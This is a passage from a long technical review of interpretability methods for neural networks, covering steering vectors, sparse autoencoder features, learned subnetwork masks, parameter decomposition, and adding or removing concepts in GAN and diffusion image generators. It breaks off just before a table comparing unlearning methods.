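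If everything after the steered layer were linear, the effects of *any* two vectors would add up, even if the vectors were random or pointed in nearly the same direction. An *R*² close to 1 is therefore evidence that the later computation is close to linear for these changes. It is not evidence that the features occupy separate parts of the space, although Mueller and colleagues suggest it is. Some linearity is expected because each layer of a transformer adds its result to the activation it receives, so a steering vector can reach the last layer partly unchanged. For the SSAEs, linearity is close to guaranteed because they work on the last layer, where the probes measure the effect.

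Additive effects could still help reduce side effects. If the effects in the example also scale with strength, someone could steer "science" at full strength and "positive" at minus half strength. "Positive" would then change by 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 and "science" by 2.0 − 0.3 = 1.7. Unmeasured concepts could still change, so this requires measuring every concept that needs protecting, just as estimating the car's writing direction required labels for roads.

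### Features that detect and features that control

The best feature for detecting a concept may be a poor choice for steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which track what is in the text, from output features, which affect what the model writes next. For each feature, they found the 20 tokens that its dictionary vector would promote most if it went straight to the model's output, then computed two scores from this list.

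The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly that are also on the list. The output score comes from a test run on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". They increase the feature by a large amount and look at the listed token that now ranks highest among the model's predictions. With *r* as its rank, *p* as its probability and |*V*| as the size of the vocabulary, they compute

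*P* = (1 − *r*/|*V*|) *p*

and subtract the value of *P* without steering. A score near 1 means that the feature can make the model produce one of its own tokens almost with certainty.

Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 randomly chosen features in each layer of Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third it was the other way around, and few features scored high on both. One feature in layer 8 that responded to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering it led the model to write about a girl with messy hair.

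The few features with high scores on both often made the model write words that accompany the concept instead of the concept's own word. For example, a feature whose top token was "contact" made the model repeat "lenses". Steering this feature to add the concept "contact" would add part of its typical context instead.

Later work also found that detection is a poor guide to steering. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) selected features by a statistical coefficient and then steered them slightly up and down. In four sets of comparisons, the coefficient and the steering effect had opposite signs in 21 to 50 percent of cases, so someone relying on the coefficient would often push the model in the wrong direction.

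Mueller and colleagues tested whether they had found side effects only because they steered input features. This time they chose features by how strongly each one influenced the probes on the last layer. Steering these features had much larger effects, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower, so the concept was no better isolated.

### Comparing SAEs with simple directions

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of steering methods. It uses 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts come from published descriptions of SAE features, which should favour SAEs if anything. A larger language model wrote training texts that contained each concept, and the researchers paired these with ordinary responses as negative examples, for a total of 144 examples per concept. The detection test included harder negatives, such as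 texts that used a related word in a different sense.

They scored detection by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a text with the concept than to one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model rated the output from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it addressed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any of them is low. These are averages over the four layers:

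| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The probe and the difference of means were equally good at detection, but the difference of means scored more than twice as high on steering. This fits the distinction between reading and writing directions, since probe training optimises only for reading the concept. Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 learns one direction for both detection and steering, and it did best among the methods that add a direction. Choosing the SAE feature with labels raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse, roughly as expected from the work on input and output features.

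SAEs may be capable of more than these scores suggest. Wu and colleagues attribute at least part of the result to poor feature descriptions. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1, the SAE score on Gemma-2-9B was 0.546 in one layer and 0.470 in the other, compared with the original 0.191 and 0.140. They describe this as a nearly threefold improvement, but their rerun without any filter scored 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter accounts for a factor of about 1.9 in the first layer and 1.2 in the second. They also averaged over only the concepts whose features passed the filter, while the scores for the competing methods cover every concept.

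In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) brought the performance of SAE steering close to that of LoRA, which trains a small number of extra weights. But they used labelled data to select and name the features, which removes part of the reason for using SAEs.

*AxBench* did not measure how steering one concept affected others, so a vector that made the text both more scientific and more cheerful could receive the top rating for "science". Its ratings for fluency and following the instruction capture general damage, and stronger steering lowered the instruction rating for every method. Arad and colleagues used *AxBench*'s ratings and a measure of how natural the text was, so they didn't test isolation either.

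### Vectors from labelled prompts

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, extract concept vectors from as few as 64 labelled prompts. *Science* published the work in 2026 under the title *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*. In each layer, they train a nonlinear predictor *f* of the concept label from the activation at the last token. They then compute its gradient at each training example, which is the direction in which a small change to the activation would change the prediction most, and combine the gradients into a matrix:

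*M* = average of ∇*f*(*a*) ∇*f*(*a*)ᵀ.

The predictor uses *M* to measure how similar two activations are, so retraining it with the new matrix gives more weight to the directions that mattered for its predictions. After several rounds, the main direction of *M* (its top eigenvector) becomes the concept vector for that layer. Steering adds a multiple of each layer's vector to that layer's activations at every token.

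Beaglehole and colleagues detect concepts by combining the vectors from all layers. On one test of whether answers contained made-up claims, this method reached 93.8 percent accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 93.5 percent for ordinary logistic probes combined across layers. On another test, the method scored 68.4 percent and the probes scored 61.4 percent, with wide margins of error. Steering worked for a broad range of concepts, including human languages, programming languages and Shakespearean English, and for some combinations, such as dishonesty in Shakespearean English.

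The paper's abstract and introduction describe how many concepts the method can steer but report no measurements of how steering one concept changes the others. Steering two concepts together doesn't measure this, because the effects can combine well even when each vector also changes other things. These side effects are worth measuring because a linear predictor could produce them. Its gradient would be the same everywhere, so the method would return the probe's own reading direction. In the car-and-road layer, this could be (1, −0.75), which removes road as it adds car. The actual predictor is nonlinear, so its vectors may behave differently, but only measurements of the other concepts could show whether they do.

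One of the researchers, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, told MIT News that the method can activate concepts in ways that prompting cannot. In *AxBench*, prompting did better on average than every steering method tested, but this method was not among them. Both could be true, because *AxBench* covers concepts that a model readily writes about when asked, whereas Beaglehole and colleagues also steer toward harmful or dishonest output.

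### Measuring more side effects

More recent studies have measured a wider range of effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) records how steering one behaviour changes each of 67 behaviours in three models from the Gemma and Qwen families. To avoid extreme settings, it first determines how strongly each behaviour can be steered before the text deteriorates. It also varies the prompts, because a side effect can appear only when the prompt allows the affected behaviour to occur.

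*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combined 11 measures of side effects in two Gemma-2 models. For methods with adjustable strength, side effects generally grew as the target concept became more prominent. When success and side effects were both counted, no method that edits activations did better than prompting overall. Some weak interventions improved scores for things they weren't meant to affect.

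One possible cause is crowding among the dictionary vectors. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that features with many neighbours pointing in similar directions needed less steering to make a model refuse a request. Its explanation is that steering one feature also moves the activation along its neighbours' directions, which helps when the neighbours promote the same behaviour. The same overlap would cause side effects when the neighbours promote different behaviours.

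Sparsity seems to help somewhat. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) compared an autoencoder with an L1 penalty to an otherwise identical one with an L2 penalty, which shrinks large values but rarely makes them zero. Both reached the target about equally well, but the L1 autoencoder moved the activation less relative to non-target classes.

### What a test on "car" would add

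Mueller and colleagues measured selectivity under favourable conditions, with four concepts, artificial sentences and two small models. They measured the effects with probes on the last layer, which can detect a change that doesn't affect what the model writes. They show a few examples of steered text. Prompted with "Once upon a time," Gemma-2-2B wrote about buying a box of pencils, and after they steered "science" it wrote about a girl with congenital heart disease. But they did not count how often the text's voice, tense or sentiment changed.

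An equivalent test on "car" would use photographs and a network's own outputs, such as its class scores or captions. To separate cars from roads, it would need photographs of each without the other. It would also need labels for many other objects. Researchers should report the score for each object separately, because a sum would depend on how many objects they happened to label.

Zero change is also the wrong standard for some of those objects. A car has wheels, so a network that detects more wheels after someone steers "car" may be responding correctly. For a better standard, researchers could measure how the network's outputs differ between photographs that are identical except for a car, then compare that difference with the effect of steering. "Person" would be harder to test because people in photographs nearly always wear clothes, which makes it difficult to say whether a change in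 "clothing" is a side effect of steering or part of how the network represents a person.

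## Finding or training a subnetwork for one concept

Probes, SAEs, erasure and steering all start from a layer's activations, and the structure in those activations may come from the data rather than from the network's computation. Suppose a network receives a car's weight and fuel consumption and uses each number separately. Heavy cars use more fuel, so the pairs of numbers lie close to a curve, and the activations computed from them will too. Researchers could find and name this curve even though nothing later in the network depends on it.

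A direction that the network does use may also fail to stand out in the activations. Suppose ten units each compute max(0, *px* + *q*) with different values of *p* and *q*, and the next layer adds their outputs to approximate *x*². The next layer uses only one direction in this ten-dimensional space. Training an SAE on the ten values does nothing to favor that direction, but the next layer's weights specify it exactly.

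There is also more than one way to describe the same activations. As with the merged feature for cars and roads, an SAE may learn a single feature for "red square" even though later layers use colour and shape separately. Because of concerns like this, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) decomposes the network's weights instead of its activations.

The objection is weaker when researchers also intervene. If moving an activation along a direction changes the output, the later layers respond to that change. But this tests only the directions someone has proposed, and a direction that roughly matches the one the network uses will often have an effect too. Studying the weights doesn't remove the need for data either, because the same weights could distinguish cars from cats or healthy tissue from tumours, depending on what the inputs represent.

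### The car detector

The best-known example of a concept read from the weights is the car detector that Olah and colleagues described in 2020, a unit in a middle layer of InceptionV1. Each earlier unit connects to it through a small grid of weights, one for each relative position in the picture. When the earlier unit is active at a position, a positive weight there raises the car unit's value and a negative weight lowers it.

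Three earlier units respond to car windows, car bodies and wheels. The window detector has positive weights at the top of the grid and negative ones at the bottom, while the wheel detector has the opposite pattern. The body detector has positive weights, especially in the lower part. The car unit therefore has a high value where windows appear above a car body and wheels, and people can read this rule directly from the weights.

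In the next layer, the weights spread the car signal over many units that mainly detect dogs, instead of keeping it in its own unit. This is an example of superposition. It suggests that mixed units do not always mean the network failed to separate two concepts, since it had already separated cars in the previous layer.

So someone looking for a "car subnetwork" would find one unit in one layer and a scattered pattern in the next. Switching off the scattered units would also interfere with detecting dogs. The weights become harder to interpret too. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, that connection stands for 25 relations that no one can consider individually.

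For simpler units that respond to curves, the researchers tested their explanation by setting the weights by hand to follow the algorithm they had found in the network. The handmade units behaved much like the originals. But this work took thousands of hours of studying individual units, and later researchers have tried to find subnetworks automatically.

### Learning which weights to keep

In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) search for a part of a network that can already do a given task. They freeze BERT's weights and learn a mask, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply the weights, so that a 0 removes a weight and a 1 keeps it. They also train a small classifier to turn the masked network's activations into labels such as "noun" or "verb".

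Gradient descent needs small changes to have small effects, so it can't choose directly between 0 and 1. Cao and colleagues give each mask value an adjustable parameter θ and some random noise. At each training step they draw a random number *U* between 0 and 1 and compute

*S* = σ( [log(*U* / (1 − *U*)) + θ] / β )

*Z* = min(1, max(0, 1.2 *S* − 0.1)).

Here σ maps its input to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how gradual the transition is. The second line stretches this range slightly and clips the result to between 0 and 1, so the mask value *Z* is exactly 0 if *S* is below about 0.08 and exactly 1 if *S* is above about 0.92. The higher θ is, the more likely *Z* is to be 1 rather than 0.

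Training minimises

task loss + λ × (average probability that *Z* is above 0).

The second term is a sparsity penalty that favours removing weights the task doesn't need. The penalty's strength, λ, is zero for the first quarter of training, rises steadily over the next half, and stays fixed for the last quarter. At the end, a threshold turns each mask value into a 0 or a 1, leaving an ordinary network with some of its weights deleted. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2025) describes this thresholding step for its version of the method.

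A mask can cover single weights, whole units or whole matrices. Cao and colleagues mainly masked units, which in BERT means about 55,000 yes-or-no choices. This mask has far less freedom than the probe they compared it with, a network with one hidden layer and more than a million adjustable numbers, but it may still have enough to learn something new. In 2018, Mallya and colleagues showed that masks alone could adapt a network trained on ImageNet to new tasks, without changing the remaining weights.

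As a control, Cao and colleagues ran the same search on BERT with random weights in its layers, first keeping the pretrained word embeddings and then randomising those too. If the mask does equally well on random weights, the search has created a solution rather than found one the network had already learned.

| Task and probe | Trained BERT | Random layers | Random layers and embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
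| Parts of speech, mask | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Parts of speech, hidden-layer probe | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Sentence structure, mask | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Sentence structure, hidden-layer probe | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Names, mask | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Names, hidden-layer probe | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

For sentence structure, the mask scored about 33 points higher on the trained layers than on random ones, which is good evidence that it found something BERT had learned. For parts of speech, the difference was only 6 points, since a word's embedding often reveals its part of speech. Cao and colleagues say that masks are also worse than the other probe at learning tasks from random networks. Their figures clearly support this only for names with everything randomised. For parts of speech, the mask did slightly better than the other probe on the random networks.

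The location of the remaining weights provides a second check. In trained BERT, the masks for parts of speech kept weights mostly in lower layers, the masks for sentence structure in somewhat higher layers, and the masks for names in still higher ones. In the networks with random layers, the remaining weights were spread evenly. If training a mask created a new solution, there would be no obvious reason for the layer order found in trained BERT.

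### What a successful mask leaves open

If a masked network still performs a task, the remaining weights are sufficient for that task, but they may also be sufficient for others. *NeuroSurgeon* (2023), a software library for this kind of analysis, includes an example with a small transformer trained on arithmetic. One mask selects a subnetwork for addition and another selects one for multiplication. Both masks delete most of the network, but in one part of the first layer they keep almost the same set of weights. Deleting that part to remove addition would presumably damage multiplication too.

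A masked network can also behave quite differently from the full one. Kumon and Yanaka trained a small transformer to translate English sentences into Japanese. In the training sentences, phrases like "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "gave the pen on the table to Liam". They then tested it on sentences in which such a phrase described the recipient, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat". The full network translated 47.0 percent of these correctly. After they trained a mask on other sentences of the new kind, the remaining subnetwork correctly translated 91.4 percent of the test sentences and still translated 99.8 percent of the familiar kind correctly.

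The subnetwork contains a solution that the full network doesn't reliably use. To learn what this solution depends on, Kumon and Yanaka used LEACE to remove information about grammar from every layer. This usually reduced accuracy to nearly zero, but not for the translation subnetwork when they removed information about the grammatical relations between words. They concluded that this subnetwork relied partly on something other than grammatical structure. So a high score doesn't guarantee that a subnetwork uses the concept researchers had in mind, or that the full network works the same way.

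A network's concepts can also change while its accuracy barely does. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) repeatedly removed the smallest weights of a ResNet-18 that sorted photographs into ten classes. After each removal, they reset the remaining weights to their starting values and retrained them. Accuracy was 84.2 percent before pruning and 84.0 percent with 70 percent of the weights gone. The most influential concepts they extracted for the class "parachute" were at first mainly colourful canopies against the sky, but from 30 percent pruning onward they increasingly mixed canopies with water, folds of fabric and unrelated textures.

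Suwal and colleagues judged these changes by eye for a single class, and retraining may have caused some of them. They also cite a 2019 study by Frankle and Bau that used Network Dissection and found that a heavily pruned ResNet-50 kept most of the concepts people could recognise. Both results could be true if single units still match concepts while the combinations of units that matter most for a class become more mixed.

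### Removing one skill and keeping another

If each skill had its own units, researchers could delete one skill and leave the others intact. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested this on an artificial task with a known structure. Each input has 24 bits. The first six are switches, and each is assigned its own three of the remaining 18 bits. If one switch is on, the network has to say whether its three bits contain an odd or even number of ones. If several are on, the network has to do the same for all their assigned bits combined.

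They trained networks on the first three switches separately and together, and on the last three in the same way. Switches from the two sets never appeared together, so a network could in principle keep the sets separate. They then measured how much each unit mattered for the combined task of the first set and deleted the least important units. Finally, they trained the network briefly on the first set again. This was too little training to learn the task from scratch, so any recovery meant that part of the original mechanism had survived.

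Michaud and colleagues could often recover some of the second skill even after deleting as many units as they could while still recovering the first. How entangled the skills were depended strongly on the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights. Some networks lost the second skill completely, while others with the same design and training data did not. Where a skill resides therefore depends partly on chance during training, so a good separation in one network doesn't imply an equally good one in another.

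Additional training made deletion work better. Michaud and colleagues continued to train on the first skill while adding a penalty proportional to

Σ √(sum of the squared weights of unit *g*),

with one term for each unit *g*. Because of the square root, the penalty favours shrinking all the weights of some units to zero over shrinking every unit a little. After 10,000 steps they could delete more units, and they could no longer recover the second skill at any level of pruning. But this changes the network, so it says less about how the original network had organised the two skills.

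Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, to specialise it in Python code. They estimated how much each unit affected the model's predictions on Python and removed the least important ones. After moderate retraining, the result was no better than when they removed units at random. This suggests that the model had no separate group of "Python units", though their method may have missed one. The importance scores were approximate, and they didn't measure how much the pruned models had lost outside Python.

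Training a new network on one skill alone may not work, because the skill may depend on simpler ones. In a version of the task with four switches and longer strings, Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks only on examples with all four switches on, and none learned the task. When they added examples with one switch on, 27 of 40 learned it. A subnetwork for the combined task may therefore need to include the parts for the simpler tasks. Likewise, a subnetwork for "car" may need a wheel detector to detect cars well, even though bicycles also have wheels.

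### Testing whether a classifier splits into parts

In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) ask whether a whole classifier can be split into one subnetwork per class. They freeze the weights and learn a separate mask for each class, aiming to delete half of the units each time. To classify an input, they run all the subnetworks and choose the class whose subnetwork gives the highest score.

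Lee and colleagues set two main conditions. The first is fidelity near the decision boundary, where a small change to the input would change the predicted class, because two networks can agree on easy examples and still differ there. They take the 20 percent of inputs for which the original network's top two scores are closest and require the combined subnetworks to agree with the original on at least 90 percent of them. They also train the masks on inputs constructed to lie close to the boundary.

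The second condition is that the subnetworks overlap little. For two sets of units *A* and *B*, the overlap is

|*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either. This may not exceed 0.5 for any pair. Each subnetwork must also leave out at least 30 percent of the units, so that it is clearly smaller than the original network.

One combination of network and task, a small BERT that sorts texts from the DBPedia dataset into 14 categories, met all the conditions. Its subnetworks disagreed with the original on 5.2 percent of the difficult inputs, and the largest overlap was 0.36. The same kind of network failed on AG News, which has four categories, with 21 percent disagreement. Two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and the vision transformer DeiT-small, failed on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. Masking individual weights in these classifiers could preserve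 more of the original decisions, but the resulting subnetworks were nearly identical.

Measuring only fidelity would miss this problem. Wanda, an existing pruning method, produced 14 subnetworks for DBPedia that disagreed with the original network on just 1 percent of the difficult inputs. But their overlap was 0.99, so they were nearly identical.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the architecture determines whether a network can be decomposed, and that language transformers are better suited to decomposition than vision models. This general claim rests on little evidence. Their language model passed the test on one of two tasks, and they tested their vision models on only one task, which differed from both language tasks.

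The limit on overlap is also loose. Two random halves of a network share half of their units on average, which gives an overlap of about 0.33. The two most similar DBPedia subnetworks had an overlap of 0.36, which means they shared about 53 percent of their units, hardly more than random halves would. The limit of 0.5 would allow them to share two-thirds. The test also doesn't require that the other classes stay intact when the units kept for one class are deleted. The DBPedia result shows that a different half of the network can handle each class, but spare capacity could explain this as well as a separate mechanism for each class could.

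### Splitting the weights themselves

A mask either keeps a weight or deletes it, which is a problem if two mechanisms share that weight. The attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) of Braun and colleagues instead writes all the network's weights as a sum of components,

θ = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + …,

where each component has a value for every weight in the network. A single weight of 0.5 could then be 0.2 in one component and 0.3 in another.

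The two-dimensional layer with cars and roads shows the difference. Suppose that the next layer simply copies the activation, so its weight matrix is

[1, 0; 0, 1] = [1, −0.75; 0, 0] + [0, 0.75; 0, 1],

with semicolons separating the rows. The first component reads the amount of car along (1, −0.75) and writes it along (1, 0). The second reads the amount of road and writes it along (0.6, 0.8). Run alone, the first component would copy cars and ignore roads. No mask could extract it, because it needs a weight of −0.75 where the network has 0. The two mechanisms both use that weight and happen to cancel.

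APD has to find such components without knowing the concepts. It trains them with three losses. The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the components. The minimality loss trains the components so that only a few are needed for any one input. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output, keeps the top few, and trains them to reproduce the original output alone. The simplicity loss penalises active components that read or write along many directions or span more layers than necessary.

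In the example, splitting the matrix into its left and right columns would be as faithful as splitting it into components for car and road, and each part would be just as simple. But the minimality loss would be higher, because a picture with only a road has the activation (0.6, 0.8), which uses both columns but only one of the car and road components.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on three toy models with known mechanisms, and it found those mechanisms in all three, with small errors. The first was the superposition model of Elhage and colleagues, where APD recovered a separate component for each made-up concept even though the concepts shared dimensions. The second computed more nonlinear functions than it had units, and the third spread such functions over several layers. These results are promising for concepts like the car in InceptionV1, which occupies one unit in one layer and a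 mixture of units in the next.

APD is still far from working on such a network. It takes a lot of compute and is sensitive to its settings, including the number of components allowed per input, and Braun and colleagues leave larger models to future work. A successor from later in 2025, stochastic parameter decomposition, reduces both problems, but its developers demonstrated it on models only slightly larger and more complex than those APD could handle. Even a successful decomposition would leave the components unnamed, so researchers would still have to compare them with labelled examples to find the one for "car".

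### Reserving a place during training

Training determines where a network represents a concept, so researchers can also try to fix the location in advance. Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced in 2020, replaces a normalisation layer in an image classifier. The new layer first transforms the activations so that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance over the training data. It then rotates them so that labelled pictures of a concept have high values along the axis assigned to that concept. Chen and colleagues applied the method to standard convolutional networks and reported little effect on accuracy.

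The layer makes a concept easier to find, but it can't fully separate concepts that occur together. If cars and roads have a correlation of 0.8, as in the earlier example, two uncorrelated axes can't both match their concepts perfectly. If they match equally well, each axis can reach a correlation of at most about 0.89 with its own concept, and it will then have a correlation of about 0.45 with the other.

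Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, controls which weights learn from which examples. The network processes each labelled example as usual, but a mask then blocks updates to all weights outside a chosen region. Examples about viruses might change only a small set of units. As Michaud and colleagues note, researchers can later remove that knowledge by deleting the region. Cloud and colleagues tried this with virology in a language model of about 0.7 billion weights, which is small by current standards but far larger than the toy models used for APD. Researchers don't need to label every relevant example, but they must choose the concept before training and can't apply the method to a finished model.

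Sparse concept anchoring, presented at an ICLR 2026 workshop, shapes the activations instead of restricting the updates. Its developers tested it on a small autoencoder that compresses colours into four or five numbers and then reconstructs the colours. They added a training loss that pulled examples labelled "red" toward one axis. About 83 labelled examples, less than 0.1 percent of the 96,064 training samples, were enough.

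They first removed red by deleting the part of each activation along this axis. The average squared error for pure red rose from 0 to about 0.28, close to the 0.25 it would be if the network replaced red with middle grey. The error for orange rose somewhat, as expected for a colour that contains red, while the errors for lime and purple stayed the same.

Deleting the weights for the red axis was less selective, because it also damaged cyan. The loss had attracted red to the axis but had not stopped the network from using the axis for other colours. So the developers added a second loss that pushed all colours away from the axis early in training, before the first loss took over. In this version, deleting the weights raised the error for red to about 0.34 and caused no measurable damage to cyan or other colours. This clearly succeeded in changing one concept while leaving unrelated ones alone,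 but in a tiny network whose concepts are all colours.

The method would be harder to apply to transformers. Each layer adds its result to the activation it receives, so information about a concept could bypass the layer with the reserved axis, and attention could bring it back from other tokens. The colour network also needed unusually long training for such a simple task, and nobody knows how training time would grow with the number of reserved concepts. Developers would also have to decide how much of one concept should disappear with another when the two occur together, as cars and roads do. In the colour network, orange partly disappeared with red.

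## Removing and inserting objects in image generators

Most of the experiments so far measured an edit's effects with probes or a network's outputs, which can miss changes that nobody thought to measure. Such changes are easier to notice in an image generator. If researchers remove the trees from a picture of a church, anyone can see whether the trees are gone and whether the church still looks the same.

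*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) reported the founding experiment of this kind on generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN's generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. During training, a second network learns to distinguish these pictures from real photographs, and the generator learns to make that harder. Bau and colleagues studied generators of churches, bedrooms, conference rooms and other scenes, all trained without labels for objects such as trees or doors.

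In an image generator, a layer's activations determine the whole picture, so they must contain information about the objects in it. Bau and colleagues asked whether a small set of units controls an object at a given place, while the other units have little effect on it.

### Finding the units for an object

*GAN Dissection* first matched units to objects by overlap, as *Network Dissection* had, using a segmentation network to outline the objects in the generated pictures. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with an overlap score of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint. Most units that matched objects were in the middle layers. The first layer had almost none, and units in the late layers matched materials, edges and colours.

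A unit that matches tables doesn't necessarily cause them. To test this, Bau and colleagues switched sets of units off by setting them to zero, and on by setting each unit to its average value at places where the object appears. If *s* is the amount of the object in a picture, the average causal effect is

effect = (average *s* with units on − average *s* with units off) / average *s* with no edit.

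For example, if trees cover 10 percent of ordinary pictures, 16 percent with the units on and 4 percent with them off, the effect is 1.2.

A layer with 512 units has more than 10³⁵ possible sets of 20, too many to test. Bau and colleagues therefore gave each unit a number between 0 and 1 that set how far to switch it, and used gradient descent to find the numbers with the largest effect while penalizing large values. They kept the 20 units with the highest numbers and used the same 20 for every picture.

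### Removing trees, people and chairs

In a follow-up, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) switched off the 20 units that best matched trees in a network that generates pictures of churches. Over 10,000 pictures, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3 percent. The trees were fewer and smaller, and the buildings looked unchanged. Where a tree had covered part of a building, the new picture showed walls and windows.

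Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator had already computed these hidden details. The later layers may instead have filled the gap left by the tree to match the surrounding building. A generated picture has no real wall behind the tree, so we can judge whether the new wall is plausible but not whether it is correct.

The removal looks selective, although Bau and colleagues measured only the loss of trees and gave examples of buildings that stayed intact. A 2018 control shows that switching off 20 units does not in itself ruin a picture. It used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of pictures and is lower when they are more alike. Switching off 20 random units left the distance from real photographs at 43.2, while switching off 20 units that caused visual glitches reduced it to 27.1.

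The 2020 follow-up did measure side effects, in a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Removing the 20 units that mattered most for "ski resort" reduced its accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4 to 53.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy across all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3 to 52.6 percent. However, this average could hide severe damage to a few classes, since it would fall by the same 0.7 points if the classifier stopped recognising about five typical classes altogether.

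Some objects were hard to remove. In conference rooms, switching off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains and windows, but only made tables and chairs smaller and sparser. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs from conference rooms. In some kinds of scene, similar-looking objects such as paintings replaced the windows. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generators had learned no alternative, since a conference room is defined by its chairs and bedrooms nearly always have windows.

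Another possible reason is that 20 units were too few. In one layer of the dining-room generator, 31 units matched tables or their parts, and in one layer of the living-room generator, 65 matched sofas. In 2020, Bau and colleagues also found that a kitchen generator could draw large windows while its best-known window unit was inactive, so other units could probably produce windows too.

### Inserting a door

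To insert an object, Bau and colleagues used 20 door units in the fourth layer of the church generator. This layer has an 8 × 8 grid, so each position corresponds to 32 × 32 pixels in the final picture. At a single position, they set the door units to their average values for doors, and they changed nothing else.

Although the units were set to the same values each time, each door had a size, orientation, material and style that suited its building. The edit could enlarge an existing door, but no door appeared in the sky or on a tree. The 2020 experiment tested the edit at every position in 10,000 pictures, with the units set to high values that they normally exceed at only 1 percent of positions. Doors were easy to add to buildings, especially over an existing window, and nearly impossible to add to trees or the sky.

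The 20 units therefore seem to carry something like "door here" rather than the appearance of a particular door. The other activations and the later layers determine what the door looks like and whether it appears at all. In the additive model, adding the writing direction for "door" always adds the same amount of door to the activation. These experiments show that the same addition can have very different effects on the picture, so testing the units in only one kind of place would give a misleading idea of what they do.

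To find out what happened to the missing doors, Bau and colleagues measured how much the insertion changed each later layer, relative to the usual size of that layer's values. The change grew from layer to layer and peaked at the twelfth. By the fourteenth, near the end of the network, identical edits caused larger changes near buildings than near trees or sky. This doesn't explain how the later layers suppress a door in the sky, which *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) still listed as an open question.

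The suppression may depend on information already present in the fourth layer. At the edited position, the other 492 units kept their sky values, and so did all the units at neighbouring positions. Bau and colleagues also selected the door units using only places where a door was present or would appear if they set all 512 units to their average values for doors. The search therefore wasn't designed to find units that could put a door in the sky, and a different set might succeed.

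### From GANs to diffusion models

More recent work mostly uses text-to-image diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. These models start with random noise and remove it gradually, often over 50 or 100 steps, until a picture emerges. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, and cross-attention layers pass this information to the network that removes the noise. Researchers want to remove concepts from these models, for example to prevent them from producing sexual images or copyrighted characters. Many removal methods retrain or edit the model's weights.

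Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, left the weights alone and used a sparse autoencoder. They trained it on activations from one cross-attention block of Stable Diffusion 1.5, collected at every denoising step. To find the features for an object such as a cat, they scored each feature *i* by

score = *m*ᵢ(with) / Σ *m*ⱼ(with) − *m*ᵢ(without) / Σ *m*ⱼ(without),

where *m*ᵢ is the feature's average amount in pictures with or without a cat, and the sums run over all features. A feature gets a high score if it accounts for a much larger share of the total in pictures of cats than in other pictures. This selected about two features per object on average.

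At every step of generating a picture, SAeUron finds the patches where a selected feature is above its usual level. It multiplies the feature's value there by a negative number, decodes the result and passes it to the next block. This goes further than switching the feature off, because it subtracts the feature's dictionary vector from an activation that may no longer contain it.

*Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) instead applies an SAE to the text encoder, removing the concept from the encoded prompt before the prompt reaches the image network. This may prevent cats from appearing in the image, but it provides little evidence about how the image network represents them.

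### Measuring what else changed

Cywiński and Deja tested their method on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 objects and 50 artistic styles. After researchers remove an object, classifiers check how often the model's pictures no longer show it, how often the other objects still appear when requested, and how often the requested style is still recognisable. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, used these scores to compare 15 methods and variants. These are seven of them, in percent:

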